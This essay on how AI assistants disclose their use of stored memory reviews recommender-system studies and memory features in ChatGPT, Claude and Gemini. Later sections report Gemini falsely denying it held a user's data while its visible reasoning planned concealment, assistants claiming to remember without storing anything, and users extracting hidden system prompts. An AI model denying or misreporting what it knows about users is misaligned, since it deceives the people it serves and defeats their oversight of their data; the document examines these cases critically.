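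In the Facebook study, users who didn't know about the filter explained the odd things they noticed by what a person had done or felt. Assistant users who don't know about stored notes could similarly take a remark based on those notes as a sign that the assistant cares about them. Revealing the filter corrected the Facebook users' mistake, which is some evidence that an explanation could also help assistant users. But a list of notes can't disprove the belief that an assistant cares in the way that seeing a friend's hidden posts disproved the belief that she never posted.

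Nineteen participants were unhappy or angry when they saw what was missing. By the end of the session, 21 appreciated the filter, often because the hidden posts were things like birthday greetings between other people. They still disagreed with many of its choices. When the researchers let them rearrange the results, they changed the visibility of 43 percent of the friends and 17 percent of the posts they were shown.

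Thirty people answered a follow-up two to six months later. Twenty-one had started trying to influence their feed, for example by clicking "like" more selectively. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. Six were less satisfied, including one who had stopped using Facebook because she felt lied to.

Eslami and colleagues did not check whether the participants' new tactics worked, and people can act confidently on a wrong theory. The paper cites an earlier case in which some users blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures, when the pictures were prominent because other users liked them.

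The 62.5 percent who didn't know about the filter were using Facebook more than a decade ago, and few people today would expect TikTok's "For You" feed to show them everything. How the others found out is more relevant to assistants. Years of membership made no difference, but all 15 people who knew about the filter had used settings to adjust their feed. Most had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and a few had compared the feed with friends' own pages. Someone using an assistant sees a single reply and can't compare it with one written without memory, so they are less likely to discover its memory through use.

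### Whether understanding helps people steer

In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested whether people who understand a recommender benefit more from it. They built an internet radio service called AuPair that chose from about 36,000 songs. Listeners could correct it by rating a song, asking for something more energetic, or telling a station to avoid music that matched a certain description.

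Sixty-two people used AuPair, a music recommender, over five days. All of them had a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and about half had another 15 minutes on how the program chose songs. That half learned, among other things, that the program treated artists as similar when people described them in similar words, and that it gave rare words more weight. Knowing this helps a listener see why a rare word like "Merseybeat" would steer a station better than a common one like "oldies".

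The researchers measured understanding with six multiple-choice questions. A right answer scored up to 4 points and a wrong one up to minus 4, depending on how confident the person was. The group with the extra lesson scored significantly higher, both immediately afterwards and five days later. The other group did not improve with use, but its members' average confidence that they understood the program rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, almost the same as in the group with the lesson (5.3). If assistants are similar, long-time users may be confident about memory without knowing much about it.

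There is weaker evidence that understanding the system helped people steer it. Listeners who understood it better were no more satisfied with their playlists, and no more likely to think that adjusting them had been worth the effort. Kulesza and colleagues emphasize that people whose understanding improved most during the five days tended to find the effort more worthwhile. But improvement accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in those ratings, and its link with satisfaction fell just short of statistical significance. The study also relied on listeners' opinions and did not measure whether a station moved towards what its listener had asked for.

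AuPair's library held about 5,300 artists, compared with more than 80,000 on the commercial service Pandora. A listener could steer the program perfectly and still be disappointed because it didn't have the right music, or be happy with songs that had nothing to do with their corrections. Satisfaction with the results therefore doesn't show whether people controlled them.

People who took the extra lesson did not find the program more demanding to use, and 22 of the 30 gained confidence in using computers, compared with 16 of the 32 who did not take it. But a researcher taught the lesson in person with prepared examples. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users has to rely on a sentence on the screen, and this study doesn't show how much people can learn from one.

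### Reasons that are incomplete or false

Short explanations are easy to get wrong. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) tested two kinds that Facebook offered. A button marked "Why am I seeing this?" gave a reason for each advert, and an Ad Preferences page listed what Facebook had inferred about the user. The researchers used a browser extension to collect 26,173 adverts and their explanations from 35 people. They then bought their own adverts and aimed them at the same people, so that they knew the true targeting criteria. Ninety-six of these campaigns reached at least one of the 35.

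Facebook's explanation gave at most one of an advertiser's criteria, however many the advertiser had used. When two criteria were of the same type, it gave the more common one in all 52 explanations the researchers collected. For an advert aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), the explanation mentioned only video games. That explanation was true, but the rarer interest better explains why a particular person saw the advert.

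An advertiser could use this rule to hide a sensitive criterion by adding another that almost everyone meets, such as using Facebook on a mobile device (2 billion users). If the two were of the same type, the user would probably see only the harmless one.

In other explanations, Facebook suggested criteria that didn't exist. The researchers specified no location in 65 campaigns, yet Facebook said in every explanation that the advertiser might want to reach people in the place where the user was. Because Facebook wrote only that there "may be" such a reason, Andreou and colleagues call these explanations misleading rather than incorrect, though a reader would hardly notice the difference.

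The Ad Preferences page had similar gaps. It listed an average of 247 attributes per person. About 4 percent of these changed from one day to the next, but the page kept no history. For 97 percent of the interests, the stated reason was too vague to act on. Users might learn that they had liked a page "related to" an interest, but not which page. The page also left out information bought from data brokers, although advertisers could use it. A Facebook representative said this was deliberate, because Facebook hadn't collected that information itself.

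Facebook's advertising system has changed a great deal since, so these results describe an earlier version, but an assistant could fail in the same way. For example, it might suggest a dinner based on two notes, one that the user is vegetarian and one that they are recovering from an eating disorder. If it explains the suggestion with "because you're vegetarian", the explanation is true but doesn't tell the user that the more sensitive note also played a part.

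Some of the reasons TikTok gave for recommending videos were false. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) used automated accounts to browse the app and collect its explanation for each recommended video. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34 percent of the videos it recommended to an account that had never posted a comment. Other reasons were generic, such as the video being popular in the user's country, and appeared in every explanation.

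Someone who comments now and then would have no reason to doubt the false explanation. Mousavi and colleagues could detect it only because they knew everything the account had done. Users therefore can't tell whether an explanation is true by how believable it sounds. A company has to generate the explanation from a record of what its system actually used, and then check it against that record.

### What the buttons do

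*Does this button work?*, a 2022 report by the non-profit Mozilla, describes an experiment on YouTube's feedback buttons. 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on videos. Mozilla randomly decided what the button did for each person. In four groups, the button sent YouTube one of the site's own feedback signals, while in a control group it sent nothing.

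Research assistants judged whether later recommendations resembled the rejected videos, and a machine-learning model classified most of the data. The table shows what share of these unwanted recommendations each signal prevented.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

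One user watched a YouTube video about what eating cookie dough for lunch did to a grandmother's bones, then removed it from their history. A week later, YouTube was recommending videos about a father who drank a lava lamp and a student who felt a sharp pain in her side. Similar videos were still appearing three months later.

*Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* (Bonggolto) reports that YouTube's spokesperson objected that the study failed to "take into account how our systems actually work". The objection is partly fair. "Don't recommend channel" promises only to remove a channel, but Mozilla's test counted similar videos from any channel. People may also dislike a bad video on a subject they love. "Not interested" comes closer to what Mozilla was testing, and many users would expect it to do more than it did. It prevented one unwanted recommendation in nine,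 the smallest effect of the four controls.

The buttons have a small effect, but many of the people Mozilla surveyed understandably thought they did nothing. Someone who sees eight unwanted videos when they would have seen nine can't tell that anything has changed.

TikTok's "Not interested" button did much better in a recent study. For *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts on the mobile app. To compare behaviors fairly, they copied one account's viewing history into several new accounts, then had each behave differently. In one test, all the accounts started with a history of watching cooking videos. Cooking then made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16 percent for those that skipped it, and 4.75 percent for those that marked each cooking video "Not interested". The last figure was not significantly different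 from that of an account with no such history.

This doesn't mean that TikTok's button is several times as good as YouTube's, because the automated accounts pressed TikTok's on every cooking video they recognized, while Mozilla's volunteers pressed YouTube's when they chose to. Few people would press a button that consistently, especially since TikTok puts its button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

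Kaplan and colleagues then ran longer experiments on three topics, five times each. After showing disinterest for 200 videos, some accounts started watching the topic again, while their twins continued to reject it. The researchers counted a relapse if the account that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

| Topic | Share of feed after watching the topic (with no such history) | Button beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after using the button |
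|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% (8.5%) | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% (1.5%) | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% (1.5%) | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The topic came back in 11 of 15 runs after skipping, and in 5 of 15 after using the button. The test could have missed smaller increases. If one account received 10 cooking videos out of 200, its twin would have needed about 25 for the topic to count as having come back.

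It can be reasonable for a feed to bring back a kind of video the user has rejected. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may want more of them, and would be annoyed if the feed ignored this. But for someone trying to give up sports betting, watching betting videos one evening shouldn't cancel out having rejected 200 of them. TikTok appears to treat "Not interested" as evidence about the user's tastes, which later evidence can outweigh, but the person who pressed the button may have meant it as an instruction.

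A background profile that an assistant rewrites from past chats could have the same problem. A user might tell the assistant to stop bringing up their running injury, then mention the injury once when asking about shoes. If the system treats the request as one more piece of evidence, the new remark could bring the topic back.

Commercial incentives may partly explain why feeds offer such weak controls. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune their feeds for outcomes such as session length and engagement. A button that removes videos people would have watched works against those goals. However, none of these experiments could show why a company designed a button as it did.

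Results like these also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments on the app and found that their results reproduced poorly and held only for a short time. Tests of assistants probably go out of date too, given that OpenAI replaced the basis of ChatGPT's memory in June 2026. A test of a memory control covers one version of the product, so the company would need to repeat it after each major change.

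### Feeling in control

The inactive button in Mozilla's control group was a placebo control, a setting or button that appears to work but has no effect. Mozilla used it to find out what the working buttons added. Other researchers have asked whether placebo controls make people happier.

In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a social media feed with settings for what it should prioritize. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, even if the settings had no effect. Users often blamed themselves when the feed did not do what they expected. *The Illusion of Performance* (2024) lists similar effects elsewhere, including computer games that players found more immersive because of fictitious power-ups.

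The effect now looks weaker than it did in 2018. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) tested it again in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* and found it "much smaller in magnitude than originally reported". Vaccaro worked on both studies, so the new result did not come from a rival group.

Evidence from psychology also suggests that people are harder to fool than the first study implied. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants to test the old claim that people feel luckier when they choose for themselves among equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances.

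The two findings are about different things, because someone can enjoy having a setting without believing that it will bring a better result. Still, companies can't count on placebo controls to please people, and researchers can't assume that satisfied users have been fooled. If a company adds a memory setting and satisfaction rises by a few points, the survey won't show whether the setting works or people just like having it. The company could find out by giving some accounts the setting and others an inactive copy, as Mozilla did, and comparing the survey responses. But an inactive memory switch would mislead people about their privacy, so it would be better to run the test on accounts that belong to the researchers.

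A control that works can also leave people worse off. Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein called this the control paradox in their 2013 paper *Misplaced Confidences*. In one experiment, they asked students to fill in a profile for a new campus networking site. They told some students that the site would publish every profile, and others that it would publish a random half. The second group faced half the risk of publication but was less willing to answer the sensitive questions. The researchers attributed this to the students having less control, since chance would decide whether their answers appeared.

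In another experiment, people revealed more when they had an explicit say over whether their answers would be published. They seemed to respond to this control and neglect what readers might do with the information afterwards, which they couldn't control. If people reveal enough extra, they end up more exposed than they would have been without the control.

A button that deletes memories could have this effect in an assistant. Suppose someone would tell the assistant about two sensitive matters if there were no button, but tells it about ten because there is one, and later deletes them all. If deletion fully removes nine of the ten, one remains, and the user is better off than without the button. If it removes only seven, three remain, and the user is worse off. The numbers are invented, but they show that whether the button protects people depends on how well it works and how much more they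 confide because of it.

### Profiles that people can read and edit

Most recommenders give users buttons but don't show them their profiles. In the 1990s, Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, argued that people should be able to read a system's profile of them, find out what it is based on, and correct it. She called such profiles "scrutable", meaning that people can understand them if they make the effort.

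Kay's um toolkit stored each belief about a user with a list of the evidence for it, such as something the user had said or done. It weighed the evidence only when an application needed an answer. Users could add evidence, so they could correct a belief without erasing what the system had observed.

Kay's approach would help users correct some of the errors in ChatGPT's notes. The note that a user likes Nirvana would appear with the request for similar bands that led to it, and the user could add that the playlist was for a friend. The system would keep that correction when it next revised the profile, so the mistake would be less likely to return.

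Kay's idea is easier to apply to an assistant than to a modern recommender. TikTok's estimate of someone's tastes presumably consists largely of numbers with no obvious meaning to a reader, whereas an assistant's notes are sentences anyone can read. Editing a note also changes the model's input, provided the page shows the real notes and not a summary.

Many people might not edit their data even if they could. Facebook's Ad Preferences page let users add interests, but of the 9,929 explanations for interests that Andreou and colleagues collected, only 25 were for interests listed as added by the user. The researchers didn't report how many interests people removed, and most of the 35 users were their colleagues or relatives. Even so, users seem to have left most of the page as Facebook had filled it in, which isn't surprising given that there were about 247 attributes to go through. The lists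 of saved memories that Dash and colleagues studied were much shorter on average and could be read in a few minutes.

Kay and Marek Czarkowski had a similar problem with a teaching system that let students inspect and change how it adapted to them. They conceded in the title of a 2006 paper on the system that learners were "not quite ready for it yet". An editable profile can still be useful if few people open it, because those who do can find errors that affect everyone. But people who never open it need other protection too.

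### Where an assistant differs

A feed shows hundreds of items, so its users can notice a pattern. The person who kept getting videos about injured bones knew that the button had failed. An assistant usually gives one reply, and that reply may look normal even if a deleted note influenced it. This makes it harder for users to tell from the replies whether a memory control works, so they depend more on tests by the company or outside researchers.

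An assistant also speaks in the first person, which a feed doesn't do, so recommender studies offer little guidance on how to word an assistant's explanations. Facebook explained one advert by saying that the computer maker Acer wanted to reach people interested in electronic music, which made clear that a company was behind it. When the participants in the Facebook study learned about the filter, one asked about Facebook, "Do they choose what they think is the best for me to see?" If an assistant says "I remembered that you don't like crowded restaurants", the sentence mentions the assistant but no company. The explanation is accurate about the note, but it may add to the impression that the assistant has a mind of its own.

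People also confide in assistants, describing a diagnosis or a quarrel in their own words, often because they want help with it. A recommender mostly infers its profile from what people watch, click and buy, and a bad inference usually wastes only a few seconds of scrolling. The control paradox matters more for assistants because users can reveal so much more to them. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed protected themselves by leaving out sensitive details, and reassuring controls could lead them to start sharing those details.

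Finally, users can ask an assistant why it said something, which takes only a few seconds and doesn't require opening the settings. Simon Willison found out where the "Half Moon Bay" sign came from by asking. Being able to ask looks like a big advantage over Facebook's button, which showed one fixed reason and didn't let users ask follow-up questions.

But the model generates its answer to such a question from its context window, as it does any other text. The context may show which notes the system supplied, but not why a search selected those and left out others. The model also has no reliable way to detect which notes changed its earlier reply. It can still give a plausible reason, much as TikTok gave comments as a reason to an account that had never commented, and it can tailor that reason to the person asking. A model that tends to agree with its users may also accept whatever explanation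 they suggest.

Researchers could check these answers the way Mousavi and colleagues checked TikTok's. They would set up accounts with a known history, ask the assistant why it gave certain replies, and compare its reasons with a log of the notes in the context window. To find out whether a note affected a reply, they would also have to remove the note and repeat the original question. Only the company can see the full log for a commercial assistant, so outsiders would need its cooperation or have to work with open-source memory systems.

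## When should an assistant say that it is using memory?

An assistant can tell users about memory when the system stores something, when stored information shapes a reply, and when users ask. A product may do this at some of these moments but not others. Claude, for example, can show a notice when it saves something about a user's health, but it appears to have instructions not to mention memory in ordinary replies.

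### When the system stores something

A notice at the time of saving reaches users while they still remember what they said, so they can correct a mistake at once. It also tells people who have never heard of the memory feature that it exists. ChatGPT's "Memory updated" notice did this for saved memories, although Zaman and Hoque found that it didn't always appear. A background profile is harder to announce because the system writes it from many chats rather than one remark. OpenAI's current help page doesn't describe any notice for changes to the profile.

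Claude used to summarize conversations after they ended, but since August 2026 it has added to its memory during the chat. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who mentions that a deadline has moved to September. Claude has the new date in the next conversation, although the user never asked it to remember the change.

By default, Claude stores nothing about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. The first time it leaves something out for this reason, it shows a notice that lets the user turn such memories on, according to an Anthropic help page. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that users who turn them on then see a notice every time Claude saves a sensitive memory.

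Limiting notices to sensitive subjects makes sense, because people stop reading messages that appear constantly. If ChatGPT announced every memory it saved, someone who sent 30 messages a day could get two or three notices daily at the saving rate Dash and colleagues found, many of them about preferences such as reply length. But users won't be told about a sensitive memory if the system fails to classify it as sensitive.

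### The case for using memory silently

Most people would find it tiresome if an assistant told them every time it used memory. In a Hacker News discussion of Gemini's memory, reproduced on the site frontpage, one commenter on the programmers' forum imagined asking what to feed a dog and getting an answer that cited "your `user_context`" for the fact that the dog is a husky. The user already knows the breed and only needs the right food. Memory also affects a reply's language, units of measurement, tone and length, and explaining all these choices would take up much of each reply.

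People don't usually mention that they're relying on memory either. A colleague who knows that someone is vegetarian picks a suitable restaurant without saying when they found out. Leaving a memory unmentioned can also protect the user's privacy. Another commenter pointed out that an assistant doesn't know who else is listening, and imagined a reply that brings up the user's history of suicidal thoughts in front of other people. Users also paste replies into emails and documents, where a reference to their private life would be out of place.

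Interviews with 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters in *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) support some of this. Eight of the interviews were specifically about memory. One user liked it when a companion asked whether the jasmine from last time had dried yet, because the question continued a shared activity instead of announcing that the companion remembered. Another described a role-play character who silently put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating a gesture from an earlier scene. These were experienced users who presumably knew that their companions had memory, so people who don't know might prefer something more explicit.

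Mentioning stored facts can also lead users to reveal more. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) examines simulated conversations with a support assistant that has memory. When the assistant mentioned a remembered detail, users tended to confirm it. Removing only these mentions from individual replies eliminated most of the effect on the user's next message. The system also stored details that the assistant introduced and the user didn't correct, so a wrong guess could end up in memory if the user ignores it.

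Anthropic seems to have accepted the argument for not mentioning memory. *Claude System Prompt (claude.ai chat interface)* (2026), a copy of Claude's instructions that a user extracted in June, tells Claude to draw on past conversations as a human colleague would, without saying that it is doing so. It bans phrases such as "I remember" and "Based on your memories", and says that memory, unlike web pages and documents, needs no attribution.

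The extracted copy carries a warning that its content is unverified. Anthropic publishes a core prompt for each model, but not the instructions on memory. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Willison describes asking Claude about a rule he couldn't find in the published prompt. Claude replied that the notes on memory and several other features were in separate blocks outside it. The extracted copy contains, word for word, a passage about abusive conversations that Willison quotes from the published prompt for the same model, so the copy is probably genuine in large part. But some lines about memory could be wrong, and Anthropic may have changed them when it redesigned the feature in August.

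### The case for saying so

People know that colleagues remember things, and roughly how much, but users who have never heard of stored notes don't know this about an assistant and have to guess how it knows about their dog. In the simulation by Yan and colleagues, users were much more likely to ask how the assistant knew something when it used memory without saying so.

Claude's extracted instructions warn it that memories can make a relationship seem closer than the facts justify, because people can keep track of only a few other lives, whereas Claude draws on a "giant database". This addresses only part of the problem, because the warning goes to Claude and the user is the one likely to have the illusion.

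An assistant has the same reason to cite its notes as to cite web pages, which is that a citation lets readers check a claim. Users can check a note about themselves faster than a web page. Someone who reads "You mentioned in March that you don't eat fish" can immediately reply that they now eat it.

To judge advice, users may also need to know whether it draws on a saved note. In the Google DeepMind experiment on relationship problems, Akbulut and colleagues found that people whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions were slightly more likely to accept its plausible suggestions than people whose chatbot did not (a difference of 0.17 standard deviations). Memory also made the chatbot seem less creepy. If both results hold up, undisclosed use of memory could make advice more persuasive without causing the unease that might lead someone to look into it.

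An assistant can explain that it is using memory in a few words. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports interviews about what happens when people tell an assistant about a disability. One participant recalled an assistant beginning a suggestion in a later chat with "Since you mentioned you were in a wheelchair", and reacted with "That's interesting." The phrase explained the suggestion and showed that the information had carried over. Axios similarly notes that mentions of past conversations can be unsettling but remind people that the company may store what they type.

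The dispute is easier to settle if we separate stating a fact from saying where it came from. Guo and colleagues distinguish between using a stored fact in a reply, linking it to an earlier conversation, and announcing that the assistant remembers. "For a husky, choose a food with plenty of protein" states the fact without mentioning memory. If the husky has died and the user now has a chihuahua, the user can spot the mistake from the words "for a husky". A reply that recommended the same food without mentioning a husky would hide the mistake.

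An assistant should usually state the facts it has assumed, unless they are too private to bring up, even if it seldom says where they came from. The source matters more when it affects how much the user should trust the answer, as when the assistant agrees with an opinion the user gave it months ago.

### Experiments on how to refer to the past

In *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (Cox, Lee and Ooi, 2023), 169 people talked to a chatbot once a week for three weeks about flossing. One version of the chatbot quoted what they had told it the week before, such as "My teeth sometimes hurt when I floss". Another paraphrased it ("Last week you said that your teeth hurt"), and a third referred to the earlier chat only in general terms.

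People found the chatbot versions that quoted or paraphrased them more engaging and more intelligent than the general version, but were no more eager to keep using them. Those who saw their exact words quoted were also more concerned that the chatbot was collecting too much personal information.

The evidence for this last effect is thin. Cox and colleagues asked six questions about privacy and compared the three versions in pairs, which makes 18 comparisons. They found one significant difference, about as many as chance alone would produce. Average ratings on all six questions were also below the midpoint of the scale, perhaps because few people consider flossing sensitive.

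A later account of the same experiment, *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024), suggests that people who see a chatbot as a conversation partner may prefer paraphrases, while those who see it as a tool may prefer exact quotes. An assistant could paraphrase in its reply and link to the original words.

The experiment weakens the claim that mentioning the past makes an assistant seem cold, since the chatbots that did so seemed more engaged. But it can't settle whether an assistant should use memory without saying so, because none of the versions used earlier remarks without mentioning the earlier chat, and all the participants knew that the researchers were storing their answers.

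### ChatGPT's Sources label

When ChatGPT has used personal context, a label called Sources may appear below the answer, leaving the reply itself unchanged. OpenAI says the label can help users review the past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files or emails that contributed. Depending on the item, they can open it, correct or delete it, or mark it as not relevant. According to a June 2026 post on longform.social, the label is a book icon, and tapping a memory brings up an explanation of why ChatGPT applied it. A user puzzled by the remark about cramped seating might find the cause in two taps.

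OpenAI warns that Sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response". Users cannot tell what is missing, as with the incomplete explanations on social media.

The label also doesn't always appear, so a reply without one could still have drawn on memory. Users could easily miss this and treat an unlabelled reply as an independent opinion. A label that usually appears could therefore mislead those users more than having no label.

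Labels can also affect trust in unhelpful ways. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of AI answers, one objectively better than the other, first without explanations and then with them. People's trust didn't always match the quality of the answers. Naming sources increased trust more than any other kind of explanation, but only for factual or technical questions, and people largely ignored sources on subjective ones. The sources were documents rather than notes about the user, so the result may not apply to memory labels. If it does, people will pay least attention to the label on questions of opinion, where memory seems to distort answers most.

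When a user shares a conversation through a link, ChatGPT leaves out the memory sources. Suppose two flatmates disagree about how to divide the rent. One asks ChatGPT, which has months of notes about how inconsiderate the other is, and sends the other a link to the answer. The answer looks neutral to the recipient, who can't see that ChatGPT had those notes.

OpenAI has a good reason to leave the sources out of shared pages, because they could expose a private email or a medical detail to anyone with the link. But a shared page could include a notice that the reply used personal context, without listing any of it.

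### When the user asks

In November 2025, the developer Jaka Jancar asked Gemini a basic programming question. At the end of its answer, Gemini mentioned that he had previously used Alembic, a tool for managing changes to a database. When he asked about this, Gemini denied having access to such information. He then clicked "Show thinking", which displays text the model writes before its reply, and found the sentence "I cannot divulge the source of my knowledge or confirm/deny its existence." The text also included a plan to apologize while avoiding information the model was not supposed to have. Jancar published the exchange in a post titled *I caught Google Gemini using my data and then covering it up*, which *Developer Discovers Google Gemini Accessing Personal Context Data* summarizes.

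Several people on Hacker News replied that the visible reasoning doesn't prove what Gemini's instructions were, because such text can be wrong. One commenter had asked why a rabbit kept sitting in the same spot on the lawn. In its reasoning, the model described the rabbit as "a charming sight" and wrote "my lawn", though it hadn't seen the rabbit and has no lawn. It could have invented a rule about secrecy in the same way.

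A real but narrower rule could also explain the denial. Some commenters suggested that Google had instructed Gemini not to mention the "user_context" unless the user brought it up, to prevent replies like the one about the husky. Jancar asked how Gemini knew about Alembic without using the term "user_context", so the model may have treated the rule as still applying.

Other commenters pointed out that Google documents the feature publicly. When Google announced Personal Context in August 2025, it said that Gemini "remembers key details and preferences you've shared", as PPC Land reported at the time. A Google (2026) support page lists the kinds of data that Gemini draws on. Google was therefore not hiding the feature, and Jancar wrote in the discussion that he had meant to accuse only Gemini "in this specific conversation" of a cover-up, not the company.

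But a help page doesn't correct a false answer in a chat. Google had switched Personal Context on by default, and Jancar seems to have learned of it only through this episode. Someone in his position who didn't open the reasoning would have believed that Gemini stored nothing about them.

Another commenter claimed to have made Gemini print much of its hidden context. According to this text, the model must not quote or summarize past conversations, or use them to justify a reply. Gemini refused when the commenter tried again a few hours later, and nobody confirmed that the text was genuine. The text makes it more plausible that Gemini has a rule against mentioning memory, but there is still no good evidence that Google told it to lie.

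Whatever the exact cause, the episode shows how a rule about style could lead to a false denial. To prevent this, Claude's extracted instructions make an exception that allows phrases such as "You mentioned" when the user asks directly about memory. Denials can also come from ignorance, so Anthropic's published *System Prompts* (2026) requires Claude to check for a suitable tool before saying that it has no access to memory or past conversations.

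When a user asks an assistant to remember something, it can also reply "I'll remember that" without storing anything. The extracted instructions require Claude to use its memory tool before confirming that it will remember or forget something, with the warning that otherwise "you are lying to them". A false confirmation matters most when the user relies on it and stops repeating an important fact, such as a drug they can't take.

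OpenAI tells users that they can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, and Anthropic's prompt for importing memories, as quoted by Willison (2026), ends by asking the old assistant to confirm whether its list is complete. Both depend on honest answers, but the assistant may be unable to tell whether its list is complete, because a system that searches old chats gives the model only the passages it finds. An honest reply to Jancar would have been something like "I have a note that you've used Alembic, and there may be others I can't see at the moment."

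Tests on accounts with a known history would also reveal false denials if the company asked the assistant, in many different wordings, how it knew something. Anthropic writes in its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, that it wants Claude to hold high standards of honesty. If Anthropic published its instructions on memory and the results of such a test, outsiders could judge whether Claude meets those standards.

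### Memory and adverts

Users who know that an assistant stores information about them may still not know what the company uses it for. Someone with a bad back may be glad to get chair suggestions based on an earlier chat, but would see them differently if a chair manufacturer had paid for them. The company could use memory to help choose an advert shown beside a reply, or to influence the recommendation itself. Users would find the influence on the recommendation much harder to notice.

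According to the extracted instructions, Anthropic shows no adverts in its own products and doesn't let advertisers pay to have Claude promote anything there. The policy doesn't cover products that other companies build on Claude, which may carry adverts.

It is less clear whether Google and OpenAI use their assistants' memory to choose adverts. BGR's *Your Google Gemini Data Is Being Used For A Lot More* quotes a statement that Google may use the text of conversations with a voice assistant to work out a person's interests for advertising, but the statement is about Google Assistant, an older product, and not Gemini. OpenAI's help page on memory covers replies, web searches, model training and safety, but doesn't mention adverts.

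People care what their information is used for. In the interviews on disability, five participants were more willing to accept further use of their information if the company didn't tie it to their identity and used it for a collective benefit. One of them had told the assistant nothing about their disability, but would share more "if I can contribute to science". Personalized adverts meet neither condition, since they depend on a profile of one person and mainly benefit a company.

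If a company uses an assistant's saved notes to choose adverts, it should explain this when it introduces memory to the user, and ask again if it adds that use later. A label on the advert comes too late to protect someone who has already confided in the assistant. The label should also identify the note, because "based on your interests" could refer to a hobby or an illness.

### A short cue that opens a full account

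Yun and colleagues, who ran the Day study, propose "translucent design", in which the assistant reveals how it works when the user asks. For memory, each reply could carry a small marker that opens a list of the notes used. This would spare users constant attributions and keep private details off the screen until they open the list, while still letting them see which notes were behind a puzzling reply.

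A book icon works only if people know they can open it. It means little to a user who has never heard of memory, and that user needs the information most. The label "Used 2 notes about you" is almost as short, and users learn the main fact from it even if they never tap it. Few of the Facebook users in Andreou and colleagues' study seem to have edited their advertising profiles, so designers should expect most people to see only the icon or label.

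A uniform cue also marks a preference for short replies the same way as a note about a breakdown. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model choose for each memory whether to ignore it, use it silently, mention it or ask permission first. They wrote instructions for making this choice and tested them on five models with 80 invented situations. In one, a user who had just finished an exam wanted ideas for a relaxing evening. Without the instructions, DeepSeek suggested putting aside the exam, the sleeplessness and the worries about failing, which brought them all up again. With the instructions, it congratulated the user and suggested a meal, a film or a walk.

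The instructions could also make a model too cautious. A user who was sleeping badly mentioned "that thing", and the notes contained two likely causes, a delayed project and a lease renewal. Grok originally named both and asked which one the user meant. With the instructions, it mentioned neither and left the user to explain.

Two language models, and no people, judged the replies. They preferred the replies written with the instructions by 15 and 23 percentage points overall. However, the instructions also contained general advice on conversation. When the researchers compared them with a version containing only that advice, on two of the models, the advantage fell to about 6 and 8 points. The results therefore give little reason to leave disclosure entirely to the model's judgment. A company could instead set fixed rules for the most important cases, such as requiring the assistant to tell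 users whenever a reply draws on their earlier opinion about the same question.

Asking permission to mention a memory can itself reveal the memory, as in "May I bring up your divorce?" Guo and colleagues therefore recommend a question that is easy to decline and doesn't reveal the memory. They also warn that "implicit use is still use", so an assistant that is asked not to mention a subject shouldn't assume it may keep using what it remembers about it silently.

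ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again" could mislead users. OpenAI says that it reduces future references to the information but doesn't delete the original source. A user who selects it for a note about their divorce may expect the divorce to stop affecting ChatGPT's advice. If it still does, the replies may give no sign of it, and the user may be able to find out only from the list behind the cue.

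## What should users be able to inspect?

A list of the notes used in one reply helps a user understand that reply, but it doesn't show wrong notes that the assistant hasn't used yet. To find those before they affect an answer, users need a page that shows what the assistant has stored about them. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have such a page now, but some show more than others.

### The pages in late 2026

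On ChatGPT's memory summary page, users can type a correction into a text field or highlight a passage and correct only that. OpenAI calls the summary a "high-level view" on its help page. When it announced the system in June, OpenAI suggested that users ask ChatGPT for more detail on a subject.

Claude stores what it remembers as a list of topics, each a short file that the user can read, edit or delete. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says the list contains everything Claude remembers. To change a topic, users describe the correction and Claude makes it, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats, so its replies may use information that isn't on the list. Those searches appear in the conversation, and Claude adds citations that link to the chats.

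Until recently, Gemini users could inspect less. They could view and edit facts they had asked Gemini to save, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains. But The Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page* (2026) reports that some users complained on Google's developer forum that they couldn't edit or delete individual memories.

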